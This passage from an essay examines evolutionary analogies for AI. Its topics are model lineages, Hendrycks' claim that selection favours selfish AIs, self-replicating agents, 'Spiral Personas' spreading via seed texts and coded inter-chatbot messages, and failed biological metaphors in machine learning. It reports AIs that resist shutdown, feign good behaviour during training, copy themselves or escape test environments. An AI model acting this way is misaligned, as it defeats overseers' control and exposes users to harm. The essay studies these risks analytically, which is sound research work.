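It is harder to estimate how likely training is to produce unintended goals. Human evolution is a single case that was not selected at random, and it differs from AI training in ways that plausibly affect the result. If both were random draws from the same group of processes, the bad result in the human case would be some evidence that bad results are common. Unlike evolution, developers choose the objective, give far more feedback and train directly on the network that will act. They can also continue training after the system understands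 what they want. Most of these differences should make it easier to get the intended goal, but a system that understands its training can also learn to behave well only as a means to another goal.

On the five tests, the preconditions fail and one counterpart is hard to measure. Researchers can calculate a model's loss or reward, but have to infer its goals from its behaviour or internal workings. The argument from fitness is therefore not a structural parallel that researchers could use to calculate the risk. The analogy does suggest a useful experiment, in which researchers create situations where the rewarded goal and its likely proxies lead to different actions. The results so far differ between models and training methods, so any estimate of the risk has to be based on those results.

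## Observation of released models: do model families and AI personas evolve?

After a model is released, people copy it, modify the copies and abandon most of them. Under mapping (c), these models form a population, and researchers can check whether it meets Lewontin's three conditions. The texts that bring out a chatbot's personality may also form a population.

| Population | What varies | How it passes on | What counts as leaving descendants |
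|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | Parameters, languages, licences | Developers start from a copy of an older model | Others build on the model |
| Companies' successive products | Abilities, behaviour, design | Developers reuse designs, data and sometimes parameters | Later models copy or imitate it |
| Chatbot personas | The texts that call them up | Users paste or post those texts | The persona appears in new chats |

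Members of all these populations vary, and new ones resemble old ones to some extent. Differential fitness is harder to establish, since a model may have many descendants because a famous company released it, not because of anything the descendants inherit.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share models and often record which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these records to draw family trees from a dataset of 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants. Eighteen came directly from the original, and only two of those had descendants of their own. Some lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations long.

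To measure inheritance, Laufer and colleagues treated each model's descriptive record as its DNA. The record lists features such as the model's licence, languages and task. They looked only at fine-tuned models and compared the terms in pairs of records, giving rare terms more weight. Related models were much more similar than random pairs, but siblings were usually more similar to each other than to their parent.

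If mutations were random, a model would resemble its parent more than its siblings. Suppose a record has 100 entries and each child changes 10 of them at random. A child then shares 90 entries with its parent, but two siblings share only about 81. If every child instead makes the same 10 changes, siblings share all 100. Laufer and colleagues found that sibling models on Hugging Face resemble each other more than they resemble their parent, and concluded that mutations there are fast and mostly run in one direction.

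Changes in individual traits confirmed this. The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, typically from a restrictive licence to a more permissive one, even where this may have broken the parent's terms. A single ordering of the 20 most common licences matched the direction of 84% of the changes. Child models also listed fewer languages, increasingly only English, and their documentation was about half as long as their parents'.

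Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products. But in the Price equation, changes between parent and child belong to the second term, not to the covariance term that represents selection. Suppose a model with a restrictive licence has eight children and one with a permissive licence has two. If all the children kept their parent's licence, the permissive share would fall from 50% to 20%. If four of the eight switched to a permissive licence, the share would rise to 60%, even though selection favoured the restrictive licence.

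To find out whether selection favours a licence, researchers would have to check whether models that carry it have more descendants than otherwise similar models. What they count also matters. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that licences for open use account for a shrinking share of downloads, mainly because licences that restrict acceptable uses are gaining share.

The record is also a questionable counterpart of DNA. A developer can change a model's licence without changing its parameters. About 30% of derived models have documentation labelled as automatically generated, so siblings may have similar records because their developers used the same tools. The parameters are a better candidate for the genotype, but Laufer and colleagues did not compare them.

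### Reconstructing ancestry from answers

Companies often keep a model's parameters and origins secret, so other researchers have tried to infer its ancestry from its answers. Geneticists can compare two populations by how often each has the different versions of a gene, called alleles. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, treated each model as a population, each prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as an allele. They gave every model 128 unfinished texts, sampled 32 continuations of each, and calculated

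similarity = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

distance = −ln(similarity)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the frequencies of a continuation in the two models, and the sums run over all prompts and continuations. Suppose there is one prompt with two possible continuations. The first model chooses them 75% and 25% of the time, and the second chooses each 50% of the time. The models' similarity is then 0.89 and their distance is 0.11. A standard algorithm from biology turns the distances between models into a tree.

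Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models, and it largely grouped them into their known families. For five descendants of the model Mistral 7B, it recovered the exact pattern of branching. But it mixed the OPT and Pythia families with some other models, probably because these models were all trained on versions of the same web data. Models trained on similar data can therefore appear to share an ancestor.

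Later work found similar strengths and limits. *LLM DNA* (2025) also built a tree from models' behaviour, and the tree generally placed older versions before newer ones, such as Llama 2 before Llama 3, without using release dates. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) assigned each of 163 models to the family of the model with the most similar answers. These assignments were right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

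Biologists' tree-building methods normally assume that common ancestors are extinct. Mistral 7B was still available alongside its descendants, so PhyloLM would place it at the tip of a branch rather than at the fork where it belongs. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) adds that PhyloLM's tree has no direction, so it cannot show which of two models came from the other.

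These trees are good evidence of heredity, but they do not test for selection. A tree can show that one branch has many more models than another without showing why. Researchers have drawn similar trees for languages and folk tales.

### Will competition make AI selfish?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, predicts which AIs will leave the most descendants. He argues that AI development will meet all of Lewontin's conditions, including heredity. Even models trained from scratch inherit from earlier ones, because developers reuse successful designs and data.

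Hendrycks then argues that natural selection tends to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has more options. It will sometimes earn more as a result, and rivals will copy it. Competition also pushes companies to supervise their AIs less. AIs that seek power or resist being switched off could then spread even if most developers wanted safe ones. This could happen quickly, because AI generations might eventually take only minutes.

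In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but reject Hendrycks's conclusion that selection will tend to make it selfish. They argue that he uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions cover breeding by humans as well as selection in the wild, but the tendency towards selfishness comes from selection in the wild. They consider an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard AI is domesticated too. GPT-5, for example, was built by developers rather than produced by GPT-4 reproducing in the wild. If developers and customers reject deceptive systems, deception lowers a model's fitness.

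Boudry and Friederich also point out that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete, but passengers and regulators punish accidents, and flying has become much safer. But domestication does not guarantee safety, since an army could select AIs for lethality.

We think this reply refutes the claim that competition makes selfishness the default, but it doesn't show that people will get the traits they want. Darwin also described "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals without planning to change the breed. Customers could similarly favour AIs that only appear useful, and Hendrycks expects this trait to spread.

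A model that understood how people select models could also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that the model would already have to be selfish, so selection would not explain where the selfishness came from. They are right about the origin, but selection could still spread a trait that training had produced by accident. They reply that such a trait would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they see no good reason to expect that.

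Researchers could test the two views by measuring a trait such as willingness to deceive in models from many companies. If Hendrycks is right, models more willing to deceive should gain more users and imitators, especially where competition is intense. If domestication is the better comparison, those models should gain fewer wherever buyers and regulators can detect deception. An increase in deception over time would not settle the question, because new training methods could make every model more deceptive regardless of which older models had succeeded.

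### AI that could evolve without breeders

Both sides agree that AIs that reproduced outside human control could become dangerous. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans choose the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* equates these with domesticated and feral evolution. The two sides disagree mainly about how safe breeding is and how close AI is to reproducing outside human control.

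*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeding can fail because developers can test only a complex AI's behavior, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in a million uses. A test with 10,000 uses has a 99% chance of missing the problem, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also selected for visible traits without understanding genetics. Breeders can produce useful animals this way, but a mistake initially affects one litter, whereas a company can give the same faulty model to millions of people at once.

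Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but warn that the ability could let uncontrolled evolution begin. A commenter on Boudry's essay added that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment, hacked Hugging Face and set up many short-lived computing environments.

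Natural selection requires more than copying. Most computer viruses reproduce without mutating, so Boudry and Friederich count them as only a marginal case. An AI that made exact copies of its parameters would also produce only clones. Selection among the copies could begin if they changed their own parameters or instructions, passed those changes on, and spread at different rates as a result. The agents in the commenter's example escaped human control, but their environments were temporary and had no successors, so they did not form a lineage.

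The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want humans to keep complete control of AI reproduction. Boudry considers the present danger overstated but supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators also need a measurable threshold for when a system has become able to evolve.

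### Personas that spread through users

A text can spread without anyone copying a model's parameters. In 2025, Adele Lopez described "Spiral Personas", characters that chatbots adopted in long conversations. The personas often talked about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness. They encouraged users to campaign for AI rights and to post "seeds" and "spores", texts that could produce a similar persona in another chat. Some users also passed messages between chatbots in a code that people cannot easily read.

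Most cases involved OpenAI's GPT-4o, after an update to its memory. Lopez recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. Lopez called a persona parasitic only if it harmed the user. One reader suggested that users who believed the personas were conscious might be acting out of misguided altruism. The reader also argued that nobody could predict which texts would spread without studying why people pass them on.

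In *Persona Parasitology* (2026), Raymond Douglas considers what follows if the comparison with parasites is correct. Douglas argues that the parasite is the underlying meme, a pattern of information that can exist in both people and models, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely friendly while the meme that produces it spreads by harming users, so judging the persona's intentions would not reveal how dangerous the meme is.

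In parasitology, the best level of harm depends on how a parasite spreads. Suppose one persona leads its user to post two seeds a week for 50 weeks, while a more disruptive one leads to ten a week but the user breaks down after five weeks. The first produces 100 seeds and the second only 50, so the milder one spreads more. Douglas applies this reasoning to several routes:

- **A long private relationship** should favour personas that do little harm, because the user has to keep returning.
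- **Posting on social media** allows more harm, because the user only needs to function long enough to post.
- **Entering the training data of future models** allows still more, because one upload may be enough.
- **Passing directly between AIs** removes selection against harming humans, although it need not favour harm.

This is more specific than calling a persona a parasite, because it predicts a relation between how a persona spreads and how much harm its users suffer. Researchers could measure both and check whether they are related as parasitology predicts.

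### The predictions for late 2026

Douglas predicted that distinct strains of persona would appear within about a year, each specialised for a different route or kind of user. If the personas still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection, and if individual personas used many routes at once, that would be evidence against the parasite comparison. Douglas also expected features that help a meme spread, such as asking users to post seeds, to persist while decorations such as spirals changed. If companies suppressed the personas, Douglas expected versions that evaded detection to appear within months. Over time, there should be many mild cases of harm, some severe ones and fewer in between.

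Since then, people have mostly reported a decline. Someone who had tracked individual cases found only about half still active in December 2025. A moderator of a Reddit forum about controlling AI estimated, without counting, that such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number. Another observer thought new cases had largely stopped appearing once GPT-4o was gone.

No published survey appears to have compared strains across routes, so Douglas's main test remains undecided in December 2026. Uniformity among strains would count against selection, but a decline is a different result. Douglas had warned that a small population might go through too few generations for strains to separate, and that replacing a model could wipe out the personas running on it. Still, nothing reported so far supports the prediction of specialised strains.

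The decline also fits a simpler explanation, that GPT-4o was unusually likely to produce mystical conversations and some users enjoyed them. On this view, personas resembled one another because they came from the same model, not because one descended from another. Seeds may have had some effect, since one user reported recreating the same persona in several companies' models by pasting in a seed text. That would be heredity, but it does not show that texts that spread better displaced others.

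To separate these explanations, researchers could run simulated conversations with and without seeds, using several models, and use the resulting texts to start the next round. Conversations that begin with seeds should produce the persona much more often if the seeds matter. If selection matters, texts that produce more copies should become more common over the rounds, and this effect should disappear when researchers choose at random which texts to pass on.

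### Selection or deliberate adaptation?

A commenter objected that AI memes can improve without mutation and selection because a language model, unlike a parasite, can predict what will persuade a reader and rewrite its message accordingly. If so, a new persona could combine several routes at once or change completely in a single conversation, and parasitology would be a poor guide to what happens next.

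Douglas had already listed this as a weakness of the comparison, along with how easily texts can recombine. Douglas argued in reply to the commenter that reasoning and selection can work together, as they do in human culture. People developed good ways of preparing food without understanding why they worked, and many people trying things discovered more than any one of them could have planned. Selection could also favour personas with sincere good intentions if companies removed only those that seemed deceptive.

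This reply shows only that selection could be responsible. The history of the texts could provide better evidence. If a model adapts its message deliberately, a new version might avoid a filter on its first attempt, and the conversation might contain reasoning about how to do so. If selection is the main cause, there should be many failed variants, and the successful ones should spread even when neither the users nor the models can explain their advantage.

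## Case reports: borrowed ideas that did not hold up

Nobody has properly tested the prediction that AI personas will split into specialised strains. Researchers have tested several older ideas borrowed from biology, and at least some of the claims made for each did not hold up. In some cases the method worked, but the biological explanation for it was wrong or unnecessary.

### Recombining good fragments

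John Holland, who developed genetic algorithms, thought they worked mainly by recombination. Each candidate solution is a string of 0s and 1s. Recombination, or crossover, cuts two parent strings and joins a piece of one to a piece of the other. If one parent has a good beginning and the other a good ending, their offspring may have both. According to the building-block hypothesis, a genetic algorithm finds short fragments that raise fitness and combines them into longer ones.

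Holland proved a theorem that fragments of above-average fitness spread through a population. But the theorem does not explain how new fragments arise, and it treats crossover only as something that slows the spread of good ones. Many researchers nevertheless believed that crossover would let genetic algorithms beat simpler methods on a wide range of hard problems. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, called this belief a "folk theorem" and designed problems to test it.

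In the simplest Royal Road problem, a 64-bit string is divided into eight blocks of eight bits. Each block of all 1s adds 8 to the fitness, and a block with even one 0 adds nothing. This makes the building blocks explicit, and crossover should be able to assemble them. The researchers expected hill climbers, which change a single string one bit at a time, to do badly because they would need several correct changes before fitness rose.

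Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, ran each method 200 times and counted how many strings it had to evaluate:

| Method | Rule | Average evaluations to reach the best string |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Selection, crossover and mutation in a population | 61,334 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climber | Try every one-bit change and take the best improvement | Never succeeded within 256,000 |
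| Next-ascent hill climber | Take each improvement as soon as it appears | Never succeeded within 256,000 |
| Random-mutation hill climber | Flip one random bit and keep the change unless fitness falls | 6,179 |

The winning hill climber, which uses random mutation, differs from the other two mainly in accepting flips that leave fitness unchanged. If a block has five 1s, no single flip in it can raise the fitness, so the other two restart from a new random string. The random-mutation climber keeps moving among equally fit strings until it happens to complete the block, much as a population can drift among genotypes with the same phenotype.

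The genetic algorithm was slow partly because of hitchhiking. When one string completed a block, its descendants soon filled the population, carrying whatever 0s it had in its other blocks. Good fragments in other strings disappeared before crossover could combine them. John Maynard Smith and John Haigh had described the same effect in natural populations in 1974, so population genetics already gave a reason to doubt the prediction.

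The later analysis explains when recombination should win. A random-mutation climber working on a single block needs about 301 evaluations. With eight blocks, only one mutation in eight falls on any particular block, and the search ends only when the slowest block is complete. The expected total is

301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,549

This is close to the measured average. Mitchell and colleagues compared it with an idealised genetic algorithm that recognises every good block, saves it and instantly combines it with the others. Each new random string tests all eight blocks at once, with a 1 in 256 chance of getting each one right, so the idealised search should take about 256 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8) ≈ 700 evaluations. The real genetic algorithm needed almost 90 times as many.

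No one can use the idealised algorithm in practice, because it requires knowing the good blocks in advance, but it shows what a real one needs. The population must be large and varied enough to test different blocks independently, and selection must be strong enough to preserve good blocks but slow enough to limit hitchhiking. These requirements partly conflict, since a high mutation rate maintains variety but also destroys finished blocks.

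Mitchell and colleagues then tried a 128-bit problem with smaller rewards, which slowed selection. In preliminary runs, the genetic algorithm completed groups of two and four neighbouring blocks much faster than the hill climber, and completed a group of four about twice as often. Neither method completed a group of eight within a million evaluations. *When A Genetic Algorithm Outperforms Hill-Climbing* (Prügel-Bennett, 2004) found a clearer advantage on a slope interrupted by hurdles, where a genetic algorithm with crossover easily beat hill climbers and a genetic algorithm without crossover.

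Recombination can therefore help, but the presence of building blocks does not guarantee that it will. Mitchell and Forrest conclude in *Fitness Landscapes* that the building-block hypothesis is not enough to identify the problems that suit genetic algorithms. The cause of the original failure was also disputed, and Howard and Sheppard re-examined it in *The Royal Road Not Taken* after other researchers had proposed several explanations.

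### Sex as an algorithm

Crossover is also a puzzle in biology, because sexual reproduction takes time and energy and breaks up successful combinations of genes. Adi Livnat, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues had suggested that breaking up these combinations is the function of sex. Because sex keeps putting each allele (a version of a gene) into new combinations, selection favours alleles that do well in many of them. They called this ability mixability.

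Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2012), in *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution*, connected this theory with a well-known learning algorithm, and a 2014 paper in the journal PNAS brought the idea to biologists. IST Austria's *Life as a kind of algorithm* (2014) explains the algorithm with football bets. A gambler listens to a panel of experts and, after each match, gives more weight to those who predicted well. In the long run the gambler does nearly as well as the best expert, without knowing at the start who that is. The rule is called the multiplicative weights update:

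new weight = old weight × (1 + ε × payoff) / (1 + ε × average payoff)

The number ε sets how quickly the weights change. In the genetic version, each gene is a player, its alleles are the possible moves, and an allele's frequency is its weight. All the genes in an organism receive the same payoff, which depends on the organism's fitness.

Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, give an example with two genes. One allele of the first gene has a frequency of 0.25. Its carriers have a fitness of 1.5 if they have one allele of the second gene, which 40% of the population has, and 1.2 if they have the other. The allele's average fitness is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.32, and the average for the whole population is 1.005. In the next generation its frequency is

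0.25 × 1.32 / 1.005 = 0.328

This multiplication by relative fitness is the replicator equation for separate generations. The update rule approaches this equation as ε grows (*Making the most of potential* gives the derivation). When selection is weak, meaning all fitnesses are close to 1, the same step also fits the rule with a small ε.

Chastain and colleagues also proved that the game between genes can have an enormous number of equilibria in which many alleles coexist. They inferred that a population need not lose much of its diversity.

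The biologist Nick Barton and two members of his group largely welcomed the comparison in a commentary on the 2014 paper. They presented it as one of several equivalent ways to describe selection, as physicists can describe motion with Newton's laws or the principle of least action. But they doubted the claim about diversity. Biologists generally believed that selection alone could not preserve several alleles in haploids (organisms with one copy of each gene), though there seemed to be no formal proof.

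Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) proved in *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* that, for two genes and under mild conditions, almost every starting population ends up with a single allele of each gene. Equilibria with a mix of alleles exist, but they are unstable.

Suppose two genes each have a red and a blue allele, and an organism's fitness is 1.1 if the colours match and 1.0 if they don't. A population with 50% of each allele stays as it is. If red rises to 51% in the first gene, red in the second gene has an average fitness of 1.051 and blue has 1.049. Red therefore spreads in the second gene, which gives red a further advantage in the first, until blue disappears from both. Novak and Barton also showed in *When does frequency-independent selection maintain genetic variation?* that constant selection eliminates variation in well-mixed haploid populations, provided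 that the alleles of different genes remain statistically independent.

Meir and Parkes found a problem with the original derivation. Chastain and colleagues had assumed this independence in every generation, but selection creates correlations between genes. In the example, the allele with a frequency of 0.328 after one generation has a partner with a frequency of 0.507. If the two were independent, their combination would have a frequency of 0.166, but its actual frequency is 0.158. Small differences like this can accumulate until the population ends up with a different genetic makeup from the one the algorithm would produce.

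Their corrected version makes the payoff depend on these correlations. It then gives the exact change in each allele's frequency for any strength of selection, so the parallel is structural at the level of individual alleles. It does not determine which alleles occur together.

Chastain and colleagues showed that each gene eventually does nearly as well as if it had used its best single allele throughout. Meir and Parkes also point out that this is automatically true once a population has settled at an equilibrium, even a bad one. In their simulations with random fitness values, most populations did not reach the best combination of alleles.

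The corrected equation also makes it harder to explain sex this way. When selection comes before recombination, the change in allele frequencies over one generation does not depend on the recombination rate. Recombination affects later generations only by changing correlations, so any advantage of sex would have to come from that effect.

### Dropout without sex

The theory of mixability was also one motivation for dropout, which randomly ignores units during training. Nitish Srivastava, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues compared units to genes in their 2014 paper on the method. A gene that cannot rely on a particular set of partners has to be useful with many, and a unit whose neighbours are often ignored should likewise learn something useful by itself. Dropout substantially reduced overfitting and became a standard technique.

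A simple example shows, without any reference to sex, why dropout might work. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by weights and adds the results. Both inputs are 1, and the output should be 1. Weights of 1 and 0 give the right answer, and so do weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Dropout deletes each input half the time and doubles the inputs it keeps, so the average output does not change. The first model then outputs either 0 or 2, with an average squared error of 1. The second outputs 1 half the time and 0 or 2 otherwise, with an average squared error of 0.5. Training with dropout therefore favors spreading the weight over both inputs.

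For any model of this kind, with a probability p of keeping each input,

average loss with dropout = ordinary loss + ((1 − p)/p) × Σ w_i² x_i²

Here x_i is an input and w_i is its weight. The extra term penalizes large weights, much like weight decay, which statisticians had used for decades. Srivastava and colleagues noted this for linear models. In 2013 Stefan Wager, Sida Wang and Percy Liang derived an approximate penalty for a wider class of models, and in 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani explained dropout as an approximation to Bayesian inference.

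Srivastava and colleagues also tried multiplying the units' outputs by random numbers from a normal distribution instead of deleting units, and this worked at least as well. The method can therefore work without removing any units. The penalty formula is exact only for linear models, so other effects may also matter in deep networks, but none of these explanations depends on genes or mating.

### Selection among neurons

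In *Neural Darwinism* (1987), the biologist Gerald Edelman proposed that brains adapt by selection among groups of neurons. In his theory, development produces varied groups, each with its own connections, and the groups that respond better to a stimulus then develop stronger connections. Edelman meant the theory to explain how a brain acquires complex abilities without a teacher or a detailed genetic plan.

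Experts disagreed about whether this was natural selection. The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod thought the analogy was sound, with a group's probability of responding again corresponding to an organism's reproductive success. Francis Crick, by then working in neuroscience, found no worthwhile analogy. He accepted that one could speak of selection among individual connections, but objected that this "would describe almost all theories of neural nets".

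*Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands, 2012) traces the disagreement to two meanings of "selection". The Price equation covers any process in which some things become more common or stronger according to their traits. Price said it applied as readily to choosing a radio station by turning a dial as to evolution. Edelman's groups of neurons fit this broad sense. But Maynard Smith defined a unit of evolution as something that multiplies, passes on its characteristics and sometimes varies in doing so. Fire does not qualify, because it multiplies without passing on its characteristics. Neither does a mule, which inherits characteristics but does not multiply. Edelman's groups do not qualify either, because a group of neurons that becomes stronger leaves no copies.

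Copying affects what a search can find, so the objection is about more than terminology. Suppose a useful group needs 20 connections set correctly, each either present or absent, and the brain starts with 1,000 random groups. The chance that any of them has all 20 right is about 0.1%. The best will typically have about 17. Strengthening that group does not correct the other three. If it could be copied over worse groups with occasional changes, there would be hundreds of variants, and some could correct the remaining connections while keeping the 17 that were right.

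Edelman's groups of neurons can also change their connections, so the system is not limited to the variants it started with. But each group has to improve separately, because a successful group's improvements cannot be passed to the others. Fernando and colleagues give examples in which parallel searches work better when successful searches share information with the rest. A good learning rule can compensate for this lack of sharing, as gradient descent does in a single network, but then the learning rule explains the improvement.

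Fernando and colleagues reviewed six supposedly Darwinian theories of the brain and found true replicators in only two. They also proposed ways neurons might copy patterns of connections or activity, but acknowledged that finding such replicators in a real brain remains a challenge. *Evolvable Neuronal Paths* proposes another basis for evolutionary search in the brain.

Crick's objection also applies to the idea that gradient descent selects among an artificial network's random starting weights. Like strengthened neurons, strengthened weights leave no descendants, so this too is selection only in the broad sense.

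### Optimisers named after animals

Genetic algorithms inspired many other search methods named after living things. In *Metaheuristics—the metaphor exposed* (2015), Kenneth Sörensen argued that the large number of such methods was damaging the field, because new terminology made it hard to see whether an algorithm was new. Felipe Campelo and Claus Aranha collected examples in an online catalogue, the Evolutionary Computation Bestiary. In a 2023 article about it, they described hundreds of barely distinguishable variants, some named after zombies, reincarnation and football. In a 2025 paper, Molina and colleagues called the growth in publications a "paradox of success".

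The grey wolf optimiser, which Seyedali Mirjalili and colleagues introduced in 2014, is a popular example. Its candidate solutions form a pack, and the best three are the leaders. For each leader, a wolf calculates

position = leader − A × |C × leader − wolf|

and then moves to the average of the three results. C is a random number between 0 and 2. A is a random number between −a and a, and a shrinks from 2 to 0 during the run. The formula is supposed to represent wolves surrounding their prey.

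In 2020 Christian Camacho-Villalón, Marco Dorigo and Thomas Stützle compared the grey wolf, firefly and bat algorithms with particle swarm optimisation, a method from 1995 in which candidate solutions move towards the best positions found so far. They concluded that all three algorithms repeated its ideas under new names.

With the wolf formula, the search also depends on where the measurement scale has its zero, a flaw that the metaphor makes harder to notice. Suppose the algorithm is looking for the best temperature for a chemical reaction, and the whole pack has gathered at 0 °C. Every term in the formula is then zero, so no wolf can move again. On the Kelvin scale, the same pack is at 273, and halfway through the run, when a is 1, each leader's term can send a wolf up to 273 degrees away. The position of zero has nothing to do with the chemistry or with hunting. Many standard test functions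 have their solution at zero, so tests that use them make the algorithm look better than it is.

A comparison with animals can supply a real mechanism. Dorigo developed ant colony optimisation from the way ants find short routes. Ants leave a scent as they walk, the scent evaporates, and shorter routes collect it faster because ants complete them sooner. The algorithm has a number for the scent on each part of a route, a rate of evaporation and a rule that favours strongly marked parts. Raising the evaporation rate predictably reduces the influence of old routes on the search.

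### What the failures were worth

Neural Darwinism failed because it lacked copying, which selection requires. The original account of sex also lacked a precondition, because it needed alleles to remain independent and they do not. On the Royal Road, hitchhiking deprived the genetic algorithm of independent samples, and a simpler algorithm outperformed it. Dropout needed no repair, but simpler mathematics made its biological explanation unnecessary. Likewise, a linear equation replaced the Lotka-Volterra terms for competing circles. The grey wolf optimiser was named after wolves, but no law about wolves supported its formula. Packard's result on the edge of chaos failed for a different reason, which is that other researchers could not reproduce it.

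Finding a missing precondition can be useful, because researchers then know what to change. Mitchell and colleagues slowed selection and got better results from crossover. Meir and Parkes included the correlations and got an exact equation. Mehta and colleagues used the comparison with games to prove something biologists had long believed, and their result contradicted the conclusion Chastain and colleagues had drawn. In each case, someone had stated the analogy precisely enough for others to find the mistake.

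Dropout shows that an analogy can lead to a good method even if it does not explain why the method works. But dropout is a famous success, and people rarely record the biological ideas that led nowhere. The Bestiary lists some, though only published ones. Without a fuller record, no one can say whether biology is a better source of ideas for machine learning than physics, statistics or trial and error.
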